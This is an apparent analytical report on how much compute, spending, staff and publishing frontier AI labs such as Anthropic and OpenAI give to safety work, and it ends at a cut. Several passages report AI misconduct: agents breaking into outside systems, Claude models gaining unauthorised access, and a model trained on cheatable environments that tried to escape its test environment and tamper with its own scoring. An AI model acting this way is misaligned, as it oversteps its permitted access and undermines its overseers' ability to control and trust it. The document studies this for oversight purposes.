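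Some research serves both safety and products, and the company should decide how to count it before knowing what percentage would result. If it counted all training on human feedback as safety work, it could meet the target with work it would have done anyway. If it counted none, it might discourage useful research that also improves its products. Counting half would be arbitrary, but if the company reported shared work separately, outsiders could recalculate the percentage under a different rule.

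Given what happened at OpenAI, the most important term may be who controls the allocation. The Superalignment team had to ask managers for chips they also needed for other work, and its requests depended heavily on Sutskever's influence. If Leike had controlled the compute, other managers would have had to ask him for it. A quarterly report would also have shown any early shortfall by October 2023, when Sutskever was still on the board and the team had nearly four years left to use the compute.

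## How much compute and money goes to safety now

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D from 13 to 20 July. Unlike OpenAI's 20% promise, this share had a definite total and period. Soni described the figures Anthropic released that day as one of the most detailed public views of how leading companies develop AI.

The release came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic tracks compute partly because how a company allocates it shows where the company concentrates its effort. Anthropic also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI development, which would make it useful in a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic expects its own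 numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

### What the 6% covers

Anthropic's safety category covers alignment, interpretability and evaluations, but not work that serves safety and capability equally. The 6% figure therefore probably excludes much of the human-feedback training that a model gets before release.

The percentage of compute used for safety also leaves out staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A company could meet all of its theorists' requests for compute and barely change that percentage.

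Anthropic adds, according to Infobae, that safety research usually needs less compute than training large frontier models. It does, but this explains only a little of the gap between safety's 6% share and the other 94%. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute spending at three other companies. If Anthropic is similar, leaving those runs out of the total would raise safety's share only to between 6.6% and 7.8%. Most of the other 94% would still be experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and internal agents, and safety researchers could use many of the same chips.

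Anthropic's figure covers only one week, and outsiders can't tell whether that week was typical. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a second figure calculated by the same rules would do more to help outsiders judge than a detailed defence of the first.

Ghaffary's term for this work, "safety monitoring", was probably a loose paraphrase. Anthropic reported on monitoring separately, under its measurement of how well it oversees AI agents. In August, the system that screens agents' actions in advance blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reviews records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand. Business Today reports that about 50 high-priority cases a week reach human reviewers.

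Adding this monitoring to the safety figure might not change it much. If each of August's billion decisions took 2,000 tokens to check, the checks would cost $2 million to $10 million a month at $1 to $5 per million tokens. That would be between 0.2% and 1% of Anthropic's monthly R&D compute costs, based on the spending figures below. The number of tokens is a guess, and longer checks would cost proportionately more.

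### What the 12% means

Sources disagree more about what Anthropic's second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Infobae and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, meaning research that AI agents carried out or directed. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a Hebrew report from the day after the announcement, says the same. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven R&D itself made up 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute.

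The first reading is almost certainly right. Four reports support it, and although they all draw on the same announcement, the same misreading is unlikely to appear in all four. Ghaffary's account is also consistent with it, despite using the word "monitoring", because both percentages in that account are safety shares that depend on the type of research. Only EconoTimes, which published more than five weeks later, uses the 12% for something other than safety.

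The two percentages together put a limit on how much of Anthropic's R&D compute was AI-driven. If f is that fraction, then:

Safety share of the remaining R&D compute = (6% − 12% × f) ÷ (1 − f)

This share can't be negative, so f can't be more than about half (57% if rounding is as favourable as possible). Within that limit, the agents' part of the compute could have been small or large:

| AI-driven part of R&D compute | Safety share of the rest | AI-driven part of safety compute |
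|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 26% | 3.9% | 52% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 80% |

The middle row uses the share of R&D work that Anthropic says Claude led in August. That figure measures work rather than compute, so the true value of f in July could be quite different.

In every row, agents' share of safety compute is twice their share of all R&D compute. This may be because safety researchers hand over more of their experiments to agents than other researchers do, perhaps because many of these experiments have a score to improve, as Chen and colleagues' did. It may also be because people still direct the largest training runs. Those runs use a great deal of capability compute, so the compute that agents direct would have a higher safety share even if safety researchers used agents no more than anyone else. The 12% is therefore poor evidence that agents make a company put safety first.

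### Converting the share into dollars

Anthropic filed for a public share sale on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware used the filing to estimate how much of the company's compute and infrastructure spending went to something other than customers:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
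| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last row is the total minus the two rows above it. It is a minimum because free access may have cost less than $0.64 billion.

Tom's Hardware reports three main costs from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026): the cost of serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Safety research is not one of them and would mostly fall under R&D, alongside capability research, which is many times larger. The filing is preliminary and warns that its information is incomplete and may change. Tom's Hardware lists several blanks, including the company's total compute commitments, that an amended version would normally fill in before the share sale.

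The filing does describe a legal duty that bears on safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors a legal basis for spending money on safety work that earns no profit, but it doesn't set an amount.

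Applying the July share of 6% to the spending estimate of $5.93 billion gives roughly $356 million over six months, or about $2 million a day. That is 4% of Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure in that period, and about 2% of its $16.3 billion in revenue.

The 6% and the $5.93 billion don't quite cover the same thing. The 6% comes from a week in July, just after the half-year that the $5.93 billion covers. The dollar total includes all internal use of Claude, including by staff who don't work on AI research, and infrastructure that Anthropic may not have counted as compute when it measured the 6%. Anthropic also uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If safety teams mostly use cheaper chips than their colleagues, their 6% of the compute would account for less than 6% of the spending.

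| Assumption | Safety compute, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 6% of $5.93 billion | $356 million |
| The true share was anywhere that rounds to 6% | $326 million to $385 million |
| Free access to Claude cost nothing | $394 million |
| Only 80% of the $5.93 billion was AI R&D | $285 million |
| Safety's average share over the half-year was 4% | $237 million |
| Safety's average share over the half-year was 8% | $474 million |

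The choice of week could matter more than any of the accounting questions. Anthropic probably spent between $240 million and $470 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026, if its share in July wasn't too unusual.

At $2 per chip-hour, $356 million would rent about 41,000 H100 chips for the whole half-year, or about 30,000 at October's rental price of $2.74. Anthropic's true cost per chip is unknown, but even 30,000 chips would let its safety researchers run about thirty 1,000-chip experiments at once, far more than any of the outside groups described earlier could afford.

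None of these totals includes pay. If a safety researcher costs the company $1 million a year, including equity and overheads, every hundred researchers would add $50 million to the half-year's bill.

When total spending grows as fast as the table shows, a safety team's share can fall even while its compute budget grows. Anthropic spent almost five times as much on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. If a safety team's compute budget had only doubled over that year, its share would have fallen by about 60%.

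Anthropic has ordered far more compute for the coming years. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will together cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. If two-thirds of that went to R&D and safety kept 6% of the R&D portion, safety researchers would have about $4 billion of compute a year, nearly six times the rate in early 2026. They may get much less, because Anthropic might use more of the new capacity for customers, and it can cancel the SpaceXAI deal, worth about $37 billion a year at full delivery, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

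### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the following month, describes the stricter monitoring that followed and reports that it uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 promise.

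The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use progressively more compute and can examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and everything that led up to them. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

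OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that was unreleased at the time, it covers all inference with tools. OpenAI does not give a total for this monitored work, so outsiders can't convert the 20% into chip-hours or a share of R&D compute. They can only calculate what it would be under different assumptions:

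Monitoring's share of R&D compute = 0.2m ÷ (1 + 0.2m)

Here m is the monitored inference as a fraction of R&D compute before OpenAI adds the monitoring.

| Monitored inference as a fraction of R&D compute | Monitoring's share of the new total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

The last row is an extreme case in which OpenAI's researchers do nothing but run models under supervision. In practice m must be well below 100%. Even in reinforcement learning, the overhead applies only to the inference that generates the model's attempts, not to the computation that then updates its parameters. If inference takes 60% of the compute in such a run, monitoring adds 12% to the total.

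The overhead would be a poor measure of safety research even if outsiders knew m, because it mainly covers safety operations and grows with capability research. If OpenAI doubled its reinforcement learning, it would need roughly twice as much compute for monitoring, but its safety researchers might not get any more.

A lower overhead could reflect more efficient monitoring. If researchers built a detector that caught the same misbehaviour with half the compute, the overhead would fall from 20% to 10% without reducing safety. If OpenAI extended its monitoring to more kinds of work with the same compute per task, its total compute for monitoring would rise, but the reported percentage would stay at 20%.

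Some press reports have confused this overhead with a share of OpenAI's resources. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* refers to "dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to policing other models. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* has a headline suggesting that AI companies now devote 20% of their resources to alignment, but its text explains that OpenAI did not mean a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, also applies the figure only to the work that the system covers, and adds that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the cost.

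According to the same announcement, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, for safety reasons, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. If the paused work would normally have used 10% of R&D compute, two weeks of it would equal about 0.4% of a year's total. That compute shouldn't be counted in a safety budget, because the chips didn't necessarily go to safety research. But the delay was still a sacrifice for a company competing with rivals, and OpenAI says that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

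According to the announcement, many of OpenAI's workloads had to stay paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. This earlier access to compute could have helped its safety researchers more than a slightly larger budget, because they could resume experiments while other teams waited. OpenAI also says it continues to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but gives no amount.

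### What other figures can and can't show

ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports OpenAI figures showing that its researchers spend an average of about $600 a day each on AI tools, while the heaviest users spend more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 for an average researcher and at least $1.75 million for the heaviest users. The average annual figure is between a third and a half of the base pay OpenAI advertises for alignment researchers.

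These amounts cover researchers in general, and the heaviest users could all be working on capabilities. If OpenAI reported the amounts by team, they would be much more useful for judging safety resources. A safety researcher who can spend $100 a day on agents could run far fewer of the automated searches that Chen and colleagues describe than a colleague who can spend $7,000, even if both had the same number of training chips.

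OpenAI has also begun to publish a measure of its pretraining progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, explains that the measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said in a personal capacity that this was a better guide to the pace of AI than compute alone, because companies keep learning to get more from the same compute. Perplexity does not show what share of a company's compute goes to safety.

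Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Nobody can calculate safety's share from these totals. Google DeepMind has published roughly how much compute it used for one safety project, the first Gemma Scope, but a company's largest projects are a poor guide to how much all its safety teams receive in a year.

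The 6% figure isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic gives safety a larger share than these companies do. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other AI companies to publish comparable measurements but acknowledges that there is no standard method for making them.

*Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a page on the EA Crux Project website, estimates that Anthropic devotes 5% to 8% of its costs to safety, or $400 million to $700 million a year, while its competitors devote 1% to 3%. Anthropic's own figure of 6% isn't directly comparable, because it covers only R&D compute and the estimate covers all the company's costs.

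The estimate also lists safety as a separate cost alongside compute and staff, even though safety research consists mostly of compute and staff. Unless the figures for those categories exclude safety's share, the table counts some money twice. Its compute figures are also far too low for 2026. They total between $3.5 billion and $5.5 billion a year, whereas Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in six months. The figure of 1% to 3% for competitors is no more reliable, so it can't support a claim that Anthropic spends several times as much on safety as its rivals.

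Hypothetical figures can also get repeated as if they were data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes compute reports that auditors could check, and gives the example of an imaginary company that uses 66% of its compute for capability R&D. By coincidence, Tom's Hardware also gives 66% as the minimum share of Anthropic's compute that goes to training, research and internal use. Unlike the example, that figure describes a real company and includes safety research.

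## How many people and papers are devoted to safety

AI companies publish even less about their safety staff than about their chips, so outsiders have to estimate the numbers from other evidence.

Company statements are the most direct evidence of how many people work on safety, but they tend to be vague. In July 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that hundreds of employees were assessing risks and fixing weaknesses, according to the news site Arab48. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. The statement came with job openings for analysts who would test whether Claude can help people make weapons, and much of that work is safety operations rather than research.

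LinkedIn profiles cover far more people, but many employees of AI companies use the title "member of technical staff" whatever they work on. The author lists of safety papers identify people who have certainly done some safety research, but they also include outside collaborators and don't show whether someone helped for a week or a year. Engineers who keep a monitoring system running may never appear on a paper. Analysts can instead guess how many full-time people a company's published research would have taken, but the result depends heavily on how productive they think researchers are.

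### Two counts of safety staff

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the leading AI companies how many people they had working on safety, but they declined to tell her. For her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 18 March 2026), she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to the column's full text, which Mint published in India as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The four companies had an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most about 3.4%.

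The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, which had 119 of the 373. The other three companies therefore had 254 between them, but the published numbers aren't enough to rank them.

Glass.ai defined safety staff broadly, as people who align models with human values, keep them secure or prevent them from harming users' mental health. It tried to include those with generic job titles, and it also counted fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Many bug hunters aren't employees, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000, which would make the percentage too high. Olson acknowledges that the search probably missed some relevant staff, which would have the opposite effect.

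OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said the estimate for Anthropic "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". An undercount is plausible given how Glass.ai collected the data, but the companies know whom they employ and declined to provide better numbers.

The 11,000 employees include sales, legal and administrative staff, so 3.4% is not safety's share of researchers. If half of the employees were technical, the same 373 people would be 6.8% of the technical staff. The total is also uncertain. Later in 2026, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 signers of a petition were 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier AI companies, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That would mean about 14,000 to 17,000 employees, although she may have been counting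 more than four companies.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) used a narrower definition of safety work but tried to cover the whole field. McAleese estimated that 67 active organisations had 604 full-time equivalents working on technical AI safety. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 620, mainly because it lists Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 people. After a reader noticed the duplicate, McAleese corrected the other version, which lists Apart Research once, with 30 people. The better figure is therefore 604.

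McAleese used an AI search tool to help find organisations, then checked their websites himself. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and research, and describes the final number as an intuitive guess. He counted policy staff separately.

| Company | Technical safety staff, 2025 (McAleese) | Policy staff, 2025 (McAleese) | Safety staff, March 2026 (Olson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | none listed | 119 |
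| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | not published |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | not published |
| Meta | 5 | none listed | not covered |
| xAI | none listed | none listed | not published |

McAleese counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, while Glass.ai also counted security and product safety. Anthropic grew in the roughly six months between the two counts, but growth is unlikely to explain most of the threefold difference.

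Readers objected that McAleese's figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating both companies' numbers because they had been growing rapidly. He added that his approach leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time, and there could be many of them.

One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen since his 2022 study and suggested that the true 2025 total might likewise be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200 people. But part of the upward revision came from a change in method. The 2022 study assumed that organisations grew steadily from one person, while the new one assumes that each has been its present size since it was founded. It therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company was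 founded. This change raises the estimates for earlier years but isn't evidence that the 2025 total is too low, and it probably makes the study's growth rate of 21% a year too low.

One academic also pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, and that many university researchers do safety work without belonging to one. McAleese agreed.

The choice of count also affects how much of the field seems to work at AI companies. In McAleese's data, the four companies employ 90 of the 604 people, or 15%. Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 people, is larger than any company's team. Replacing his figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with Olson's 373 would raise the companies' share to about 42%. That calculation mixes two definitions, so it exaggerates the change, but the 15% is probably too low.

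### Which teams belong in the count

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers alignment, safeguards against dangerous use, security against theft and sabotage, and policy work to help governments manage risks across the industry. All four can make AI safer, but only some of the people working on them do safety research.

A count of alignment researchers would leave out Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, because the team works on misuse. Counting everyone who works on safety would include the team, but also people who review suspicious accounts rather than do research. A count of safety researchers should include the team and exclude the reviewers, but outsiders often can't tell them apart by job title.

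The effect on a percentage can be large. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, including 80 who work on alignment, interpretability and evaluations, 60 on misuse, 120 on security and 40 on policy:

| Teams included | People | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and evaluations | 80 | 4% |
| Also misuse prevention | 140 | 7% |
| Also security | 260 | 13% |
| Also policy | 300 | 15% |

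Security staff make the most difference to the count and are the hardest to classify. Protecting a model from theft matters for safety because a thief could run it without safeguards. But a company would employ many of the same people to protect its trade secrets and customer data even if its models were harmless. Including the policy staff McAleese lists also changes the count, raising OpenAI's by two-thirds and Google DeepMind's by a third. Anthropic's stays the same because he lists no policy staff there.

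Reorganisations can also change a count of safety staff without changing anyone's work. OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and moved senior members to other teams to handle cyber and biological risks. OpenAI disputed this (update to Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A spokesperson told an Indian outlet that the team still existed and that the research leaders for each risk reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

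Under either account, the same people could still be doing the same assessments. Someone counting by team name could record the loss of the whole team or no loss, depending on which account they believed. Counting the hours people spend on each kind of work would avoid this problem, but only the company could do that.

### The safety share of publications

Publications are easier to count than people because companies want the public to see them. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave the titles to Gemini-Flash-3, a language model from Google, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded each safety probability to zero or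 one and fitted a curve to show how each company's share of safety publications had changed.

OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly and Anthropic's was clearly falling. Finke began with the common view in AI safety circles that Anthropic puts the most effort into safety and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are about equal behind it. He was surprised to conclude that someone judging only by recent output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally. He suggested that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

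The samples are too small to support a firm ranking. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If half of one year's posts are about safety, the 90% confidence interval for that year runs from roughly 30% to 70%. Finke's curves combine several years of data, which narrows the intervals. However, he noted in the version he posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum, that the intervals still overlapped or nearly did.

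Rounding can also miscount research that serves both safety and capability. If the classifier gives each of ten such titles a 40% probability of being about safety, the expected number of safety papers is four, but rounding each probability down to zero gives a count of zero. The classifier used only titles, which may not show whether a study of how to make a model follow instructions is about safety or capability.

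Finke's data also left out a large part of Anthropic's safety research. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many posts only on its separate *Alignment Science Blog*, which Finke had not searched. In March 2026 alone, that blog carried at least three research posts. Suppose Anthropic's main research page has 17 posts in a year, eight of them about safety, and the other blog has 12, all about safety. Leaving out the second blog would reduce the safety share from 69% to 47%. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts there, the safety share on its main page would fall even if its safety research was growing. Finke accepted the criticism and said he would probably need to make a second version.

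Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of scientific research that has little to do with its frontier models, which lowers safety's share of the total. Its index also lists research papers, whereas posts on OpenAI's blog are usually major announcements. Finke discounted the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two for this reason.

Even a complete list of publications would be a poor guide to how a company divides its effort, because companies publish far more of some kinds of research than others. Finke had expected successful capability research to be published after about six months. One reader disagreed, arguing that frontier companies rarely publish anything that would help rivals improve their models. The reader thought that only private data could show what fraction of research on frontier models is about safety.

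Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year. It publishes 80% of the safety projects and 10% of the capability projects, which makes eight safety papers and nine capability papers. Safety then makes up 47% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. If the company published only 5% of its capability projects, safety's share of its publications would rise to 64%, even though it did no more safety research.

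Companies can also withhold safety research from publication. Finke wrote that safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind seemed to have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish. This is secondhand evidence from a few people, but if it is right, Google DeepMind's publications understate its safety work more than its rivals' publications understate theirs.

Counting publications also favors people who publish often. Google DeepMind's huge first set of autoencoders would count as one paper, the same as a short note on an experiment that took an afternoon. A team that splits one study into four posts quadruples its count. Finke said the biggest fault of his analysis was that it treated every publication as equal, and he suggested using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors or some other measure of effort. He said he had accurately measured something with a doubtful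 connection to what he wanted to know. Weighting would improve the measure somewhat, but it would still miss research that companies never publish.

### Staff reassigned to safety work in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic moved many employees from other work to security and safety. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on 31 August, disclosed that it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The post was mainly about incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, so readers could easily assume the incidents had caused the move. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as one of the changes made in response to them. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* mentioned only security, not reliability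 or privacy, and gave no dates for the move.

Anthropic says the move came several months earlier. Its security team began a company-wide effort in early April because the team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The reassignment was temporary, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer, before Anthropic disclosed the first incidents on 30 July.

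A headcount depends heavily on when it is taken. If the 150 engineers spent an average of three months on this work, they contributed about 38 full-time equivalents over the year. A count in May could have included all 150, while a count in August might have included none. Olson's count, which came out before the move began, gave a figure of 119 for Anthropic. Her definition includes security, so adding the 150 engineers would have more than doubled that figure. McAleese's count of technical safety researchers would not have changed.

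Probably very little of the engineers' work was safety research. Anthropic lists results such as blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights, and making internal services verify each other's identity. These are valuable protections, but they apply methods that security engineers already knew. The effort may have delayed some safety research. Anthropic says the effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary, but doesn't specify which research.

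Anthropic also moved researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, but hasn't said how many. These people were better placed to contribute to safety research because they already knew how to train and test frontier models. Anthropic hasn't described their work in detail, so it's unclear whether they did contribute.

Operational work can still lead to research. Also in April, Anthropic paused changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules that models train on) for about a month. Staff checked the environments, found problems in more than 10% of them, and put those back into use only after fixing them. Some had allowed models to get high scores by cheating. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments of this kind, which its monitoring or quality reviews had identified. In simulations, the model tried to break out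 of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own scoring. The same model misbehaved less before this training.

The experiment was safety research because it produced evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to much more dangerous behaviour. The researchers could run it partly because other staff had done the routine work of finding the faulty environments. Counting only researchers would leave out that contribution, but counting everyone involved would overstate how many people were doing research.

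A second reassignment, in November 2026, seems more likely to increase safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws to control the pace of AI development and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

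A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) described the staff moves as a significant shift of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That may be right, but Anthropic hasn't published how many people went to each kind of work. Most of them could have gone to security, since the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own.

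Even a minority of the latest 100 could make a substantial difference to alignment research. If a quarter of them went into alignment and stayed, that would add 25 people, compared with the 40 technical safety researchers McAleese attributed to Anthropic in 2025. Their output would depend on whether they got enough chips, but they may be able to use the newest models sooner than capability researchers. Mathur reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research, while safety and security teams can start as soon as the company clears the model for internal use.

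## How large the safety share should be and where it should come from

Anthropic's safety researchers used about 6% of its R&D compute in the one week for which it has published a figure. Several groups think AI companies should devote a much larger share to safety, but they calculate that share from different totals. A company that followed one of their proposals would have to decide whether to take the extra chips from serving customers or from capability research.

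### The call for one third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, 2023) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. An AI R&D budget pays for salaries as well as chips.

The researchers give several reasons for spending more on safety. They estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. They don't expect bigger models alone to solve the main safety problems, and they argue that being unprepared for extreme risks would be far worse than preparing too early. These reasons don't explain why the share should be one third rather than a fifth or a half, and the paper includes no calculation. It calls the amount "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities" and cites a 2021 paper by Hendrycks,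 Carlini and colleagues on unsolved safety problems. But a company that spent a third of its budget on safety and the rest on capability would spend twice as much on capability. Spending on the two would be equal only if another third went to something else, such as product development.

Chinese and Western scientists asked for the same fraction in a statement after a meeting in October 2023. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting. All four also co-wrote the paper, so the two calls are closer to one proposal than to two independent ones. The statement's other demands included mandatory registration, outside audits of advanced models and immediate shutdown procedures for unsafe AI, according to the summary in Emerging Technology Observatory's *IDAIS-Oxford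 Statement (2023)* (2023).

The third proposed by Bengio and colleagues covers more kinds of work than Anthropic's 6%. It includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, but also research on reducing bias, reflecting the values of different populations, and defending society against AI-enabled cyberattacks and influence campaigns.

### How much safety researchers could use

One objection to such a large increase is that safety research may lack the absorptive capacity for it, meaning that most of the extra money, compute or staff would be wasted. A third of Anthropic's estimated R&D compute spending in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2 billion, compared with the roughly $356 million that a 6% share implies. At October's rental price, $2 billion would have paid for about 165,000 H100s for the whole half-year. Glass.ai counted 119 people working on safety at Anthropic in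 March, so each would have had nearly 1,400 chips, enough to run a 1,000-chip experiment continuously.

Raising safety's share of compute from 6% to a third multiplies its compute by about 5.6. In the production function described earlier, with a weight of 0.5 on staff and staff numbers unchanged, research output grows by a factor of 1.7 if the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute is 0.5, 2.4 if it is 1 and 2.8 if it is 2. The extra compute would produce much less research per chip than the compute safety teams already have.

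However, a few very large projects could use up the money. Fourteen automated searches of the largest kind costed earlier, at about $138 million each, would take almost all of the $2 billion. Companies can also move researchers from capability work to safety, as Anthropic did in 2026, or use AI agents as additional staff.

OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute with a reported 1% or 2% of the company's total, but that doesn't show that researchers could use a third of all R&D spending well. Someone would have to choose fourteen searches worth $138 million each. One third is therefore easier to defend as a goal for several years from now than as a requirement for next quarter. A company could raise the share in steps, checking before each increase whether its safety researchers had used the last one well.

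### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes that the US government set two minimums for how AI companies use their compute. For example, companies would have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.

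The main purpose is to slow capability research as AI begins to automate its own development. The 70% minimum lets companies keep earning money while they slow down. The minimum would be a large change for Anthropic, which spent at most about 34% of its compute and infrastructure budget on serving paying customers and free users in the first half of 2026.

A regulator enforcing a safety minimum would struggle to judge the purpose of dual-use research, because companies know far more about their own experiments than it does. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. If a company used that compute to find a better training method, it would pay for the whole discovery and its competitors would get it for free. Auditors would then mostly need to check that the company had published the work, instead of judging its purpose.

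Publication has its own drawbacks. Researchers might avoid testing the company's newest code because publishing the tests would reveal it, and their results would then be less relevant to the models that matter most. The proposal would let companies withhold some material, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Any published capability discoveries would also help foreign developers not subject to the rule.

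The AI Futures Project proposes starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum towards 25% if this produced safety progress without too much capability progress. Companies could also meet it by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. This partly addresses the worry about absorptive capacity, because many outside researchers have ideas they lack the compute to test.

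Slower development could help safety researchers even if their share stayed the same. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) summarises a September 2026 essay by Amodei as arguing for using the time gained to do safety research. A team with a constant number of chips would get a third more chip-hours in 24 months than in 18. But the extra time is less useful for studying dangers that appear only in models the company hasn't built yet.

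### Gan's model

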